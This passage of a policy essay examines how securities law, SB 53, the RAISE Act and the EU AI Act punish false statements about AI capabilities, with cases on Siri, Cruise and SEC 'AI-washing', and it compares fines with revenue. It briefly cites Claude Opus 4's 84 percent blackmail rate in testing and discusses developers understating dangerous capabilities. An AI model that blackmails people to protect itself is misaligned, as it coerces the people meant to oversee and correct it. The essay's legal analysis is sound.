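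Many courts treat the safe harbor's two protections as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings may escape liability for a forecast it knew was false. That may be acceptable if it gets companies to publish sales forecasts, but an AI law should not protect a developer that predicts its model will be harmless when its own staff expect it to be dangerous.

### Claims about AI in court

The shareholder suit over Apple's Siri voice assistant involves both a forecast and a claim about the present. Apple announced AI features for Siri in June 2024 and, according to the shareholders, promised them for that fall. In March 2025 it postponed some of them. Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service allege that Apple barely had a working prototype and used video mock-ups to present the features. Apple replies that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the work would take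 longer, according to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*.

On February 25, 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Both sides have finished their written arguments, according to *Apple, Inc*, the law firm Kessler Topaz's page on the case, but there was no sign of a ruling by early December. The suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about its compliance with a court order on app sales. If the case succeeds, someone will have to work out how much of the fall in Apple's share price came from Siri.

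iPhone buyers have got further with a separate claim of false advertising. Apple agreed in May to pay $250 million to settle it, and a judge had given preliminary approval by July, according to MacTech's *Apple’s class action lawsuit over the delayed ‘more personalized’ Siri* (2026).

Precise claims are easier to challenge than vague ones. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. As Pao and colleagues describe the case, Cruise executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4." In March 2025, the judge ruled that investors could not sue over "fully driverless," because they would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But they could sue over "Level 4," because an engineering standard defines the term and the judge could compare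 the claim with that definition.

AI developers also use labels with published definitions, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability. These definitions come from company policy rather than an industry standard, so a court might give them less weight. But a developer that says its model is below "Critical" is still making a claim that others can check.

The SEC's recent cases involve much cruder claims. It brought no AI cases in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). The SEC alleges that Cryptoaiml advertised its trading signals as 98 percent accurate but made no trades, and that TSAI Pro rented out trading bots that did not exist. The startup GenesisAI, which had raised more than $5.3 million from investors, settled claims that it invented a customer waitlist.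 Its former chief executive agreed to repay $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty.

In 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was monitoring what AI companies tell investors. In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to concern how AI companies finance their growth. None of the SEC's cases has required it to establish what a frontier model can do.

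Nearly all of these companies are accused of claiming too much, but a developer that wanted to avoid new restrictions would be more likely to understate what its AI can do. Securities law can punish understatement too. Basic's shareholders sued because they had sold at too low a price after the company denied good news. But a hidden ability to help make a weapon will probably affect the share price only if it becomes public.

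### Fines and revenue

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The Act excuses a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can break the law. SB 53 is stricter in this respect than Rule 10b-5, under which carelessness alone is not enough for liability.

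The penalties are much weaker, though. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The Act also bars smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban on false statements. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The violations it can fine include giving misleading information in response to its requests.

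Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company would take in about $67.8 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion.

Lying is profitable, on average, unless the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is larger than the gain. The last column is based on an assumed one-in-ten chance of being caught.

| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it in revenue | Largest gain it would deter |
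|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $1 million | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation, $3 million | 23 minutes | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, about $2 billion | 11 days | About $200 million |

California's fine is the same share of Anthropic's revenue as 88 cents is of a $60,000 salary. Anthropic keeps only part of its revenue as profit, and a court might count several violations in one false report, but fines for 100 violations would still equal only 13 hours of revenue. If a false report let a developer of this size release a model a week early, the extra sales could easily exceed the fine.

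A developer caught lying may lose customers and staff in addition to being fined. It might also face a consumer-protection case, because SB 53 leaves its duties under other laws in place. These consequences deter lying, but they depend on somebody discovering the lie.

### Auditors for AI

California and New York do not require a developer to have its capability reports audited. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the auditors themselves. Audits of company accounts needed both a duty to hire an auditor and a way to supervise auditors.

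On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. But investors might be able to sue a listed company that made false statements to them about following it, such as saying it had appointed an independent auditor when it hadn't.

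An audit can also give false comfort. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the easiest audit would check only whether they did. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass that audit every year. An auditor should also repeat some of the dangerous-capability tests, with its own staff choosing the tools and the number of attempts.

### When nobody has a loss to sue over

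Investors who lose money because of a false financial statement want it back. If a company's lie raises its share price by $5 and investors buy 200 million shares before the truth comes out, they lose about $1 billion. A law firm that expects to keep a fifth of whatever it recovers has a strong reason to look for evidence, and the investors pay nothing if the suit fails.

A false capability report may leave nobody with a measurable loss. If a developer hides a test showing that its model can help make a pathogen, and nobody uses the model that way for a year, millions of people have faced a danger without knowing it, but none has been harmed. Federal courts generally don't award damages for a risk that has not led to harm. If an attack does follow, the victims will struggle to prove that an honest report would have prevented it, and the damages may be more than the company can pay.

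A separate clause in SB 53 also excludes investors' losses from the definition of catastrophe, so a fall in share value does not count toward the $1 billion in property damage. This is sensible, because otherwise bad news about a large developer could qualify as a catastrophe. But the exclusion leaves the attorney general with no private plaintiffs to help enforce the ban on false statements.

Customers could put some pressure on developers to report accurately. Those who paid for a model that can't do what the developer promised have suffered a loss, as iPhone buyers claimed they had. But they have much less reason to complain about a model that is more capable than the developer admitted. A competitor that loses sales to a developer that lies about its safety record can sometimes sue for false advertising, and it has the expertise to spot the lie. But competitors might also use such suits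 to slow each other down.

Paying insiders to report is more promising because they can see the unpublished test results. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and in a retaliation suit it shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither law provides awards. Copying the SEC's program wouldn't help much by itself, because it pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the largest single fine under SB 53 is exactly $1 million. Even without that minimum, a 30 percent award from such a fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

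The closest substitute for investors' suits would be a fine based on revenue, with part of it paid to the person who exposed the lie. If a developer the size of Anthropic had to pay 1 percent of its annual revenue, or about $678 million, a 10 percent award would be almost $68 million. The law could cap awards well below that. The law would also need to let the regulator rerun tests, because a whistleblower can't reveal the result of a test the company never ran.

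### When investors can challenge a safety statement

Listed developers face both systems. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements made outside SEC filings. In the Texas Gulf case, the appeals court applied it to a press release because the company could expect investors to act on it. Investors also read system cards and safety frameworks, so a false statement in one of them could lead to a fraud suit if the share price falls once the truth comes out. The damages could be thousands of times larger than California's maximum fine.

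The AI laws also help investors prove what a company knew. After the Cruise accident, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, though it was required to tell regulators what had actually happened. The judge found that the two accounts differed enough for investors to argue that the public statements were false and that the company knew it. Pao and colleagues expect AI incident reports to serve the same purpose.

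Connecticut's new law, SB 5, requires large developers to send their directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 requires them to share such warnings with officers and directors each quarter. A director who has read the summary will find it hard to claim ignorance later. But investors usually can't demand these documents until a judge has let their suit proceed. Cruise's full account became public when California suspended its permit, but a confidential risk summary might never be made public.

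Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, advise companies to make sure their public statements match their reports to regulators and to keep evidence for each claim. This advice should make developers more honest. They also advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "fully," and to prefer plain language that nobody can test against a technical definition.

Developers will probably be more candid where the law requires specific facts and use more boilerplate elsewhere. A developer can't replace a required summary of test results with a slogan, but it can leave out findings that the law doesn't require, such as Claude Opus 4's 84 percent blackmail rate. Publishing that rate gave critics a number to quote and gave Anthropic no legal protection. Companies that now voluntarily publish hundreds of pages may decide it is safer to publish 30.

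Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting a developer that publishes a test result in good faith, along with the method and its known weaknesses, even if later tests contradict the result. SB 53's good-faith defense offers much of this protection, but it does not apply to investors' suits under federal law. Congress would have to create a defense for those suits, and that defense should exclude a developer that ran several tests and published only the most reassuring result.
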